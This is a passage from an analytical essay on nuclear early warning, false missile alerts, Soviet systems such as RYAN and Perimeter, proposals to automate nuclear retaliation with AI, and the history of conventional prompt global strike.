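Robert Gates, later defence secretary, told a more frightening story about Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski had decided that the United States must retaliate and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 may fit June better, given the fault NORAD had then.

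NORAD's routine messages to SAC and the Pentagon normally reported "000" missiles. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros became twos, and the messages showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines, the president's command aircraft taxied into position, and another command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Commanders checked the satellites and radars, found nothing unusual and halted the preparations. NORAD kept its computers running for three days to find the fault, and on 6 June the false message appeared again. Engineers blamed a chip that cost 46 cents, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that they could not make it fail again in tests. Brown warned him to expect other false alerts, but said he trusted the people who read the data.

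Before these incidents, the McDonnell Douglas analysts had called the chance of matching false alarms from two different warning systems "infinitesimal". That is about right for independent systems. If two sensors each gave one six-minute false alarm a year, at random times, the alarms would overlap about once in 44,000 years. But in November 1979, screens at three command centres showed the same false attack because they shared a faulty source. Their agreement was therefore no evidence of a real attack, and the officers were safe only because they could still check the sensors separately.

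Sensors also make errors. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

The best-known sensor error came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system falsely detected five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors within minutes, before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He later said that he had doubted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

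The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov, the officer who doubted the warning, with preventing a Soviet launch alone, but no one can know that he did. His job was to report warnings, and his superiors would have had to believe the report and order an attack. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces, holds that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. However, the American government report that The World describes concluded that Soviet leaders in 1983 believed the United States might be seeking the ability to launch a first strike. A superior with that fear might have believed the warning of five missiles that Petrov doubted.

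### China's early-warning counterstrike

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and it long planned to retaliate only after an attack. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on Chinese military power repeats its judgement that China is moving toward "early-warning counterstrike", meaning launch on warning. A month earlier, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported that China already had the infrastructure and command structures to support launch on warning.

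Chinese military writings from 2013 onward imply that launching on warning is compatible with the no-first-use promise, since the enemy would have fired first. If the warning were false, however, China would be firing first. Chinese strategists have disagreed about the posture, and as of 2023 most of the country's nuclear forces had not adopted it. Some analysts also see a political drawback, because having only minutes to decide would give the army more influence over a decision that the Communist Party has always kept for its leader.

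The usual explanation for the change is that China fears American weapons. Accurate conventional missiles might destroy part of its force, and missile defences might then intercept much of the rest. In the earlier model, this means S has risen for China. This explanation does not involve AI, although software that helped find Chinese missiles would add to the fear. The Pentagon's account may also be unreliable, because it is describing a rival and because outsiders can see silos and radars more easily than the instructions given to Chinese commanders.

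### What AI does in missile warning

General Cotton also promised in his Senate testimony that a human would be "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. Taken literally, "informing" extends that promise to warning as well as launch. Hays, like Shanahan, finds no sign that the United States has decided to put AI into the critical points of NC3, and says most analysts would limit it to supporting work.

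AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that governments will keep AI out of launch decisions because no leader wants to give up the most important choice of his life. It adds that nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces have less need for software to find them quickly. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about launch authority but less reassuring about warning, where people feel pressed for time and software could influence a decision without formally making it.

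The US military is already working on AI for missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior.

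The last of these might have helped in 1979, 1980 and 1983, since equipment failed each time. Petrov asked why an enemy would send only five missiles, and that reasoning would be harder to automate. Agahi doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

Software that merges data from all the sensors would also sit between the sensors and the command posts, much as NORAD's faulty computers did, so a mistake in it might give every command post the same wrong picture. American practice calls for confirmation from independent types of sensor, and Hays asks how officers should weigh data from newer satellite networks that have not passed the strict certification for nuclear systems. An AI summary would be useful if it drew attention to a disagreement between a certified satellite and a radar, but dangerous if it hid one.

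### Where the saved minutes go

Faster checking by AI would help least when warning time is shortest. If AI cut the checking time in the table from six minutes to one, the leader would have seventeen minutes to decide instead of twelve when a satellite detected an ICBM, and seven instead of two with radar alone. With the submarine missile, the leader would still be one minute short. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which can evade sensors until late in their flight, may reduce the total time for a decision to under ten minutes. With nine minutes' warning, a one-minute check and seven minutes to launch would leave one minute to decide.

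Hays thinks that where AI does help, clearer data could allow longer conferences with more people. The false alarm of November 1979 supports him, because the command aircraft might have stayed on the ground if officers had been able to compare the display with satellite data in one minute instead of six. Good filtering could also stop a false alarm before it reached a president, who would then not need the extra minutes.

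But the history of launch on warning gives reason to doubt that governments will use the extra time to think. The same satellites that exposed the false attack in 1979 had helped make launch on warning practical for the United States. Soviet officials at first ruled it out because their sensors were too poor, and Blair argued that it became central to their posture once the sensors improved. China is now building warning systems and moving in the same direction. All three governments also feared for their missiles, so better sensors may have made the policy possible without being the reason for it. Even so, an insecure government whose leader would have only two minutes to decide might reject launch on warning as unworkable, but accept it if AI extended that time to seven minutes.

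Some arithmetic helps in assessing the fear that officers will trust a wrong alert. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that the warning system gives one false alarm a year. Over that period, officers would see 1,001 alarms, one of them real. Now suppose AI removes 99 of every 100 false alarms and misses no real attack. Ten false alarms remain beside the real one, so each alarm has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. In a crisis that made an attack ten times as likely, the chance would be one half, which is above the 0.3 at which striking first became the better option in the earlier model.

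Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously if it came from a system that gives fewer false alarms. The risk of war by mistake depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. If AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer, the risk rises only if leaders become more than 100 times as likely to act on each one. That could happen. People who see a false alarm every year learn to doubt the system, and their chance of acting on one may be tiny, perhaps one in several thousand. A crew that has never seen a false alarm might be far more willing to believe its first.

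No experiment has measured AI's effect on officers who would handle a real nuclear warning. Hays cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when automation leaves too little time to deliberate. Shanahan expects that in a nuclear crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence given to the president. Commanders could reduce that danger by using any minutes AI saves to check the original sensors separately, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, but they would have to write that check into the procedure in advance.

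## Soviet computers for detecting and answering a surprise attack

The Soviet Union had as little time to respond to a nuclear attack as the United States, and much of its nuclear force was vulnerable to a surprise strike. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, reported in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that around 1980 no Soviet bombers waited on runway alert and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea. The missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but no more than three political leaders could release them, and they would usually have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and give the order. Three general secretaries of the Communist Party died between November 1982 and March 1985.

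Soviet officials used computers both to detect a surprise attack and to answer one. Through Operation RYAN, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, hoped to recognise an American first strike while the Americans were still preparing it. Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, was meant to send a retaliatory order if an attack had killed everyone authorised to give one. Neither used machine learning. RYAN could give a frightened government reasons to act early, but Perimeter could in theory encourage it to wait, because the country could still retaliate if its leaders were killed.

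### A score for American superiority

RYAN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the board's report calls it VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise". The name refers to both a computer model, which the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using later in the decade, and an intelligence collection programme. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA monograph (Fischer, 1997), recounts that the programme began when Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for an attack.

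The model compared the total power of the two countries. It held about 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The state planning agency sent them secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The results reportedly went to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, once a month.

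Soviet power was scored relative to American power, which was always set at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but would have preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly dropped to 45. The experts regarded 40 as critical. Below that level, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

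Because the American figure was fixed at 100, the Soviet score could fall without any hostile act. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 60 would drop to 45. A long American boom would therefore have looked like a growing danger of attack.

The model rested on the assumption that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. In Schelling's terms, the score was evidence about F, how much the Americans would lose by striking first, but the KGB treated it as a guide to p, the probability that they would strike first. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB when the alert began, did not make that inference in private. In July 1981 he told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and wanted superiority so that they could win without fighting. *The War Scare That Wasn't*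 (Miles, 2020) takes the conversation from the East German archives.

The board claimed in its report that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors have blacked out the source. The board called such an attack preemptive, though it would be closer to a preventive strike, since a low score doesn't indicate that an attack on the Soviet Union is imminent. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans. But the board suspected that Soviet leaders took the scores seriously, because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

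### Signs of attack, on request

The KGB told its officers abroad to identify, for example, the routes and destinations that Western officials would use in an evacuation. Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky's 1990 history *KGB* lists two other signs they were to look for: lights burning late in ministries and a rise in the price of donated blood. The price of blood was a poor indicator in Britain, where donors are not paid.

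Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. By his account, colleagues who did not believe an attack was coming sent alarming reports anyway because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters then took the reports as confirmation. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the computer model had a similar flaw, because the Soviets gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression.

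Suppose, as an invented example, that headquarters initially puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. It assumes that an officer will send an alarming report nine times in ten if an attack is coming and one time in ten if not. One report raises its estimate to about 8 per cent, and a second, from another city, raises it to about 45 per cent, above the 0.3 threshold of the earlier example. But if officers who want to please send alarming reports eight times in ten when nothing is happening, the two reports should have raised the estimate only to about 1.3 per cent. Collecting more of these reports, or adding them up faster, would make headquarters more confident that an attack was coming without making it better informed.

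### Able Archer

The argument over RYAN's effects is mostly about Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack.

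The rehearsal came at a tense time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations they would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Soviet-bloc sources put it at 2,500. Soviet war plans also used exercises as cover for mobilisation, which made it natural to suspect NATO of doing the same.

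Gordievsky said he saw urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November and concluded that the KGB feared the countdown to a nuclear war might have begun. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert, and that the Soviets had taken steps previously seen only in real crises. It concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

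Miles thinks this danger is a myth. He traces most of the evidence for a near-war back to Gordievsky, who told the story several times. The KGB documents Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYAN existed, but none connects it with Able Archer. Soviet officials' memoirs discuss the airliner at length but don't mention the exercise. Scholars who have used East European archives are much less alarmed than those who rely on Western ones. Miles points out that American officials' views of what Soviet leaders believed are not evidence that the leaders believed it. He also says RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time.

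That last point is hard to reconcile with the board's account of monthly scores. The two may partly concern different things, since a model of the economic and military balance could have been running while the KGB and its allies were still organising the search for warning signs. Miles's case also has gaps, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and former officials have reasons to leave a panic out of their memoirs.

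Even so, Miles seems to be right to doubt the strongest version of the story, that Moscow considered attacking first. An alert among air forces in Germany and Poland shows that some commanders were worried or careful, not that anyone in Moscow was considering an attack, and the board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned". The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet talk of war in those years was "both" fear and propaganda. Nobody has produced a Soviet order that resulted from a RYAN score or report, so RYAN is weak evidence that a computer pushed a government toward striking first, though it is better evidence that a frightened government will build a machine that tends to confirm its fears.

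That week, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. The board thought that he and his colleagues had acted correctly but on instinct, since nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. An automated system programmed to match the other side's alert level would have raised American readiness, which would have given Soviet commanders a real change to report.

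### How Perimeter worked

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, publicly questioned three times whether the country's ailing leaders could make a nuclear decision in time. The board suspected him of hinting that they should delegate some launch authority to the General Staff in advance. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, delegated it on very narrow conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the sequence:

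1. Someone in authority activates the system, which otherwise does nothing.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground shock and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a working link to the leadership. A working link means that the leaders can give the order themselves.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

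The officer could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The system therefore still needed someone to switch it on and someone to launch the command rockets. David Hoffman's 2009 history *The Dead Hand* describes a version without any officers, which the Soviets considered but did not build.

Perimeter required much stronger evidence of an attack than a warning system does. A satellite fault like that of September 1983 could not have set it off, because nothing had exploded. An earthquake would produce ground shock but no radiation, and a reactor accident would produce radiation but not the shock of a nuclear blast.

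### Whether it gave leaders more time

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued after the Cold War that the system made a hasty launch less likely. Nicholas Thompson reported his reasoning in *Wired* in 2009. A leader who sees a warning and fears he will be dead in ten minutes has to launch now or risk never retaliating. If he can turn on Perimeter, he can wait to see whether the warning is real, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival.

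Schelling compared two mistakes, launching on a false alarm and waiting during a real attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first does 100 units of harm and the second adds 40 because the country loses its chance to retaliate. The leader should then launch only if he thinks the chance of a real attack is above 100/140, or about 71 per cent. If Perimeter makes retaliation nearly certain, waiting might add only 5 units, which raises the threshold to 100/105, or about 95 per cent. With other figures, the threshold would still rise as the harm from waiting fell. An early launch would not save Soviet cities. It would mainly protect the country's ability to retaliate, which Perimeter also protects.

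This is a good argument, probably the best for any automation of nuclear command. But it depends on leaders trusting the system and remembering to use it in a crisis. No one has shown that a Soviet leader ever waited because Perimeter existed. The Soviet Union also kept its ability to launch quickly alongside Perimeter.

Perimeter's guarantee of retaliation could also discourage the Americans from trying to kill the Soviet leadership, but only if they knew about it, and Moscow kept the system secret. In 1990 the board wrote that in the early 1980s the Soviet arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless" if the leaders failed to give the order. Perimeter was not yet fully in service in that period, but an American planner who still believed this a few years later would have seen an advantage in killing the leaders first.

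Perimeter could also have wrongly registered an attack because its two main conditions were not independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could meet both by setting off the sensors and cutting the link. If that explosion were an accident or the work of terrorists, and Perimeter happened to be on, the officer in the bunker would receive authority to start a nuclear war. He would be cut off from his superiors and would know little beyond what the system reported. He might have had no equivalent of the satellites that American officers could check directly in 1979. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) adds the danger of deliberate interference by an enemy or a third party.

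### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were leaving so little time that a first strike might cripple American command before a president could respond. They have since repeated the proposal.

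Almost nobody has supported them, even among people who are otherwise optimistic about AI in this field. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI could improve warning and arms control verification, wrote in 2021 that "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making." They want an accountable person to make the moral judgement about any use of nuclear weapons.

There is also a technical objection. Perimeter followed fixed rules, so an engineer could list the conditions under which it would transfer authority. Like launch detectors, a machine-learning system would have almost no real attacks to learn from. Schwartz and Horowitz note that such systems are also more opaque, which could lead to errors that a system like Perimeter would be less likely to make. Blair's more robust command system would address the worry that an attack would cut the president off, without giving a machine any authority.

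### Automation in the service of an attack

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to answer a nuclear attack, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls it "fundamentally *defensive*". But what such a system defends depends on its trigger. A system set to fire after a nuclear explosion at home protects the homeland. A government that had just invaded another country could instead set it to fire when foreign aircraft take off to help that country, and so use it to protect a conquest.

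Giving a computer launch authority is attractive because it might make nuclear threats more believable. Russia would risk its own destruction if it used a nuclear weapon against a NATO member, so NATO has reason to think a Russian threat to do so is a bluff. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer with launch authority might have the same effect, because it would not hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone had programmed it to.

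Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British respondents. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

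The first sample was 800 members of the public, each of whom read one of the two versions. The second sample, of about 1,060, read milder wording that left out the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The third was 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

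| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for NATO acting anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

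In the first sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Total support for defying Putin was still between 42 and 47 per cent. The researchers had also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly, but found no significant effect on any of these. They suspect that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

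The MPs matter most because they are closest to real decisions, and their answers fit the theory least well. The theory is that automation works by making a threat more believable, but the MPs found the automated and non-automated threats equally believable and were still more inclined to give in to the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Either is possible, but the 9-point difference among 117 MPs is a net shift of about ten people, and its p-value of about 0.02 would narrowly miss significance under the strictest common correction for testing three outcomes at once. Schwartz and Horowitz say the MPs' answers on credibility suggest that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

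Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the public's fear of accidents may encourage the target to back down. But this fear also raises p, because the target now has to fear a launch even if it does nothing, and a government that could destroy the launch system might decide to do so first. Britain has no hope of disarming Russia, so in this scenario it has little temptation to strike first. A country with a few vulnerable missiles that made the same threat would take a much greater risk.

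The experiment also assumed that the threatened side's own intelligence services had confirmed that the machine was on, which would be hard to achieve in reality. Schwartz and Horowitz think that a real government could demonstrate the system or make public and private statements about it, and that even an uncertain claim might have some effect. But any leader who handed a launch decision to a computer would have a strong reason to keep a hidden way of stopping it, and NATO would suspect this. The threat's credibility would then depend, as before, on whether NATO thought Putin was willing to use nuclear weapons.

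## Conventional deep strike and prompt global strike

Non-nuclear forces also wanted weapons that act within minutes, well before anyone offered them AI. In Europe the reason was mainly a shortage of troops. NATO expected a Soviet attack on West Germany to come in waves, with the first breaking through the defences and the divisions behind it driving through the gap. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had more troops and could choose where to mass them, while NATO had spread its army corps along the border and could not easily move them north or south. NATO did not want to give up German territory by falling back, and as a defensive alliance it avoided planning to counterattack across the border. Its members were also unwilling to pay for many more divisions.

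### Hitting the second wave

*Introduction and Background*, a chapter of a 1987 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, explains that NATO's remedy would be to attack the follow-on divisions while they were still on the roads and railways, so that they reached the front weakened and in "drips and drabs".

Moving columns are hard to hit with slow weapons, because a column travelling at 20 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away an hour after a scout sees it. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Assault Breaker, a four-year programme to deal with this problem. It combined radars, lasers, electro-optical sensors and data processors that engineers had until then developed separately, according to DARPA's *Assault Breaker*. An airborne radar would follow the vehicles, computers would turn its tracks into aim points, and a missile would release small munitions that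 homed in on the tanks. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* places the programme within a wider American effort to make up for Soviet numbers with technology. Assault Breaker was a demonstration, but it led to systems that the armed forces used, including the JSTARS radar aircraft.

In 1982 the US Army published a matching doctrine, AirLand Battle, which called for strikes deep behind the enemy's front to break up an offensive, combined with counterattacks to regain the initiative. NATO approved its own version, Follow-on Forces Attack, on 9 November 1984. It covered only the deep strikes, but many Europeans confused it with AirLand Battle, whose counterattacks they disliked.

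The purpose was fairly cautious. NATO reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if its conventional defence failed, and slowing the second wave would give its leaders longer before they faced that choice. Some allies were still uneasy, because a long conventional war would have wrecked West Germany, and Moscow might have been more willing to start one if it did not expect a nuclear reply.

### The reconnaissance-strike complex

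Soviet officers saw that the important change was connecting sensors, computers and missiles into a single system that finds a target and hits it before the target can move. They called this a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1985 Major General Vorobyev put Assault Breaker's whole cycle at six to ten minutes. In that time the column in the earlier example would travel only two or three kilometres.

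*Soviet Responses to FOFA*, another chapter of the 1987 study, collects Soviet writings on the subject. The Soviet writers seem to have worried most that NATO could strike faster than Soviet commanders could decide. Vorobyev noted that in the Second World War a regiment often had three or four days to prepare an offensive. Soviet planners discussed putting more divisions into the first wave and dispersing and camouflaging the rest, although dispersed troops would advance more slowly. They also worked on automating command and encouraged junior officers to use their initiative, although the army had usually penalised it.

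Finally, they proposed to strike first. Vorobyev wanted Soviet forces to stay constantly ready, hide their own preparations, look for signs that NATO was preparing its precision weapons, and destroy those weapons before NATO could fire them.

The CIA's *Military Thought (USSR): Reconnaissance Combat Functions for Reconnaissance*, a translation from a Soviet military journal, gives a formula for the time available to preempt an enemy weapon. It takes the time the enemy still needs to prepare the weapon when reconnaissance detects it, and subtracts the time one's own side needs to process the report and organise a strike. Suppose, as an invented example, that a launcher needs 30 more minutes to get ready when it is detected, while processing the report takes 15 minutes and organising the strike takes 20. The result is minus 5 minutes, so the attack comes too late. If computers cut each of the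 two steps to 5 minutes, the attacker has 20 minutes to spare, so faster command makes preemption possible without any change in the missiles.

However, this is poor evidence that Assault Breaker made the Soviet Union want to preempt. The formula concerned NATO's nuclear weapons, and the CIA's reference number for the translation suggests a date of 1975, three years before Assault Breaker began. Moscow said it might have to build its own reconnaissance-strike complexes in answer to NATO, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought they were part of a broader Soviet plan for a war in Europe. Vorobyev was also writing about how to win a battle, so he may have meant only the "operational preemption" described earlier. The danger is that it would be hard for an army to wait until a war had started before following his advice. An army that watches for preparations, stays at high readiness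 and conceals its activity looks to its rival as if it is about to attack.

NATO's plan may even have given the alliance better warning of an attack. If the Soviet Union expected strikes on its roads and railways, it would have had to choose between surprising NATO and making sure its reinforcements got through. Bringing them forward before the war would have made Soviet intentions much clearer, though 1914 suggests that early mobilisation has its own dangers.

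A 1984 Soviet propaganda article in *Moscow News* made the more alarming claim that nobody could tell a conventional cruise missile from a nuclear one, so the side under attack would have to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and would have to switch to automatic launch in advance. Moscow wanted to turn Europeans against the plan and had decided against a fully automatic Perimeter, so the threat was probably a bluff. But it was reasonable to argue that nobody could tell the missiles apart, and members of Congress made much the same point twenty years later about an American missile.

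### Posen and the northern flank

According to FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation*, Marshal Ogarkov contrasted the relative stability of conventional war with the innate instability of nuclear war throughout his writings. The American political scientist Barry Posen doubted that the two would stay separate. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that a major conventional war could push leaders toward decisions they neither intended nor wanted.

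Posen argues that a conventional war can turn nuclear even if nobody means it to, which he calls inadvertent escalation. A commander in such a war has good reasons to destroy enemy radars, airfields and submarines. But the enemy's nuclear forces may depend on those radars and airfields, or may include some of the submarines. As the enemy loses them, its second-strike capability shrinks, and its leaders can't tell whether that was the aim. They may decide to use nuclear weapons while they still have them.

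Posen's example was the sea and coast around northern Norway, near the Soviet Northern Fleet's bases on the Kola Peninsula. The fleet's attack submarines could sink the convoys carrying American reinforcements to Europe, so NATO had reason to destroy those submarines near their bases. But the fleet also had submarines armed with nuclear missiles in the same waters. NATO crews hunting in the Barents Sea would have had trouble telling the two types apart under water, and strikes on the ports and airfields would have left both types less protected. A campaign to save the convoys could have looked to Moscow like the start of a counterforce attack. In the earlier model, F would fall for the United States and S would rise for the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders would have reason to think that the Americans knew it.

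NATO had a choice about how to protect the convoys. In his later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Posen compared "offensive" sea control, which means going after the submarines near their bases, with "defensive" sea control, which relies on a barrier between them and the shipping lanes. Defensive sea control leaves the missile submarines alone but lets the enemy's attack submarines out of port. The book treats the pressure to escalate as a natural part of conventional war on land, at sea and in the air, rather than the product of an accident.

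The war never happened, so nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted. They might have absorbed the losses, knowing that using nuclear weapons would be suicidal. The argument holds even if they wouldn't have panicked, as long as they would have become less sure that their forces would survive. It also gets stronger as conventional war gets faster, because leaders who lose submarines quickly have less time to ask the other side what it is doing than leaders who lose them over several weeks.

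### Any target within an hour

After the Cold War the United States kept fewer forces abroad and was less sure where it would have to fight. In 2003 the Pentagon defined a new mission called prompt global strike, the ability to hit any target on Earth with a conventional weapon in as little as an hour, without nearby bases. The Air Force wanted to plan and carry out such attacks in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

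The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021) describes the situations that planners had in mind. In 2001 the United States had no bases near Afghanistan and took several weeks to prepare its attack on al-Qaeda, whose leaders could hide in the mountains. In 2009 a Pentagon advisory board listed five cases that might call for a very rapid strike:

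- A powerful rival has destroyed an American satellite.
- Terrorists have shipped nuclear material to a neutral country.
- A small package of weapons of mass destruction is sitting temporarily in a rural part of a neutral country.
- The leaders of a terrorist group have gathered at a known place.
- A hostile state with one nuclear weapon is threatening to use it on an American ally.

The last of these would be a preemptive strike if the threat was about to be carried out. Some of the others look more like preventive strikes. All five depend on knowing exactly where the target is, and most analysts thought American intelligence could not yet locate targets that precisely. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in 2007 that a sudden strike would need "very powerful, very convincing intelligence". An aircraft already circling nearby can also be a better weapon than a fast missile against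 a target that appears briefly, because the aircraft can hit it within minutes, while a missile launched from far away may arrive after the target has moved.

### Why Congress refused the conventional Trident

The quickest way to get such a weapon was to put conventional warheads on a missile the Navy already had, the Trident, which American ballistic missile submarines carry with nuclear warheads. In 2006 the Navy proposed to convert two of the 24 missiles on each of 12 submarines and leave the other 22 nuclear. Each converted missile would have carried four conventional warheads, for a total of 96. Only four of the submarines, with eight converted missiles between them, would have been within range of their targets at any time.

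A foreign radar operator would therefore have seen a type of missile that had always carried nuclear warheads rise from a submarine that still carried them. Many likely targets lay south of Russia and China, so a long-range missile fired at them over the North Pole would have seemed for several minutes to be heading for one of those countries. Congress had worried about such confusion since 2003, when it considered an Air Force plan to put a conventional glider on a long-range missile. In 2004 it allowed research on the glider to continue but banned spending on a weapon.

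The Navy asked for $127 million for the conventional Trident in its 2007 budget. The armed services committees of both houses objected that Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. Congress provided only $20 million for research useful to any version of prompt global strike, plus $5 million for a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The next year the Navy asked for $175.4 million. Congress again refused, and put $100 million into a single account for the whole mission. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted any resulting weapon to be "clearly and unambiguously non-nuclear". Members also refused because they doubted the Navy's schedule and did not want to choose a weapon before the Pentagon had finished comparing the alternatives.

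The National Academies replied in 2008 that the risk was real but did not justify abandoning the weapons. They argued that Russia had tracked hundreds of missile launches and could work out where a missile was going, and that no other nuclear state could then detect an American launch. The second point is weaker now because China is building a warning system.

The United States could also have reduced the risk by telling Russia about a launch in advance, or over a dedicated hotline immediately afterwards. But the US government wanted these missiles for emergencies that left almost no time, and a warning takes time to send, receive and believe. Inspections would not have helped much either, because crews could have changed the warheads after the inspectors left.

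### What the Pentagon built instead

The Pentagon turned to boost-glide weapons, in which a rocket releases a glider that flies to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. Officials argued that Russia could tell these hypersonic gliders from nuclear ballistic missiles because they would use new boosters and fly lower. Congress had reduced the danger that Russia would mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, but the gliders can change course after launch, which makes their targets harder to predict. The National Academies had warned that this could increase the risk of a misunderstanding.

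A glider with global range failed in two test flights. A shorter-range Army design did better, and in 2012 the Pentagon dropped "global" from the mission's name. The Army and Navy now share one glider, called Dark Eagle in the Army's truck-launched version and Conventional Prompt Strike in the Navy's.

Dark Eagle was supposed to enter service in 2023. The Army took it to an exercise in Australia in July 2025, missed a new deadline that September, and formally activated the first battery in Washington state in December, according to El Cronista's *United States completes deployment of its new hypersonic missile* (2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the battery was still waiting for its first operational missiles in March 2026. That November, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, said the battery was fully fielded. A Bloomberg report a month earlier had said it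 was not, and UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready* (2026) notes that Lozano did not directly deny that report.
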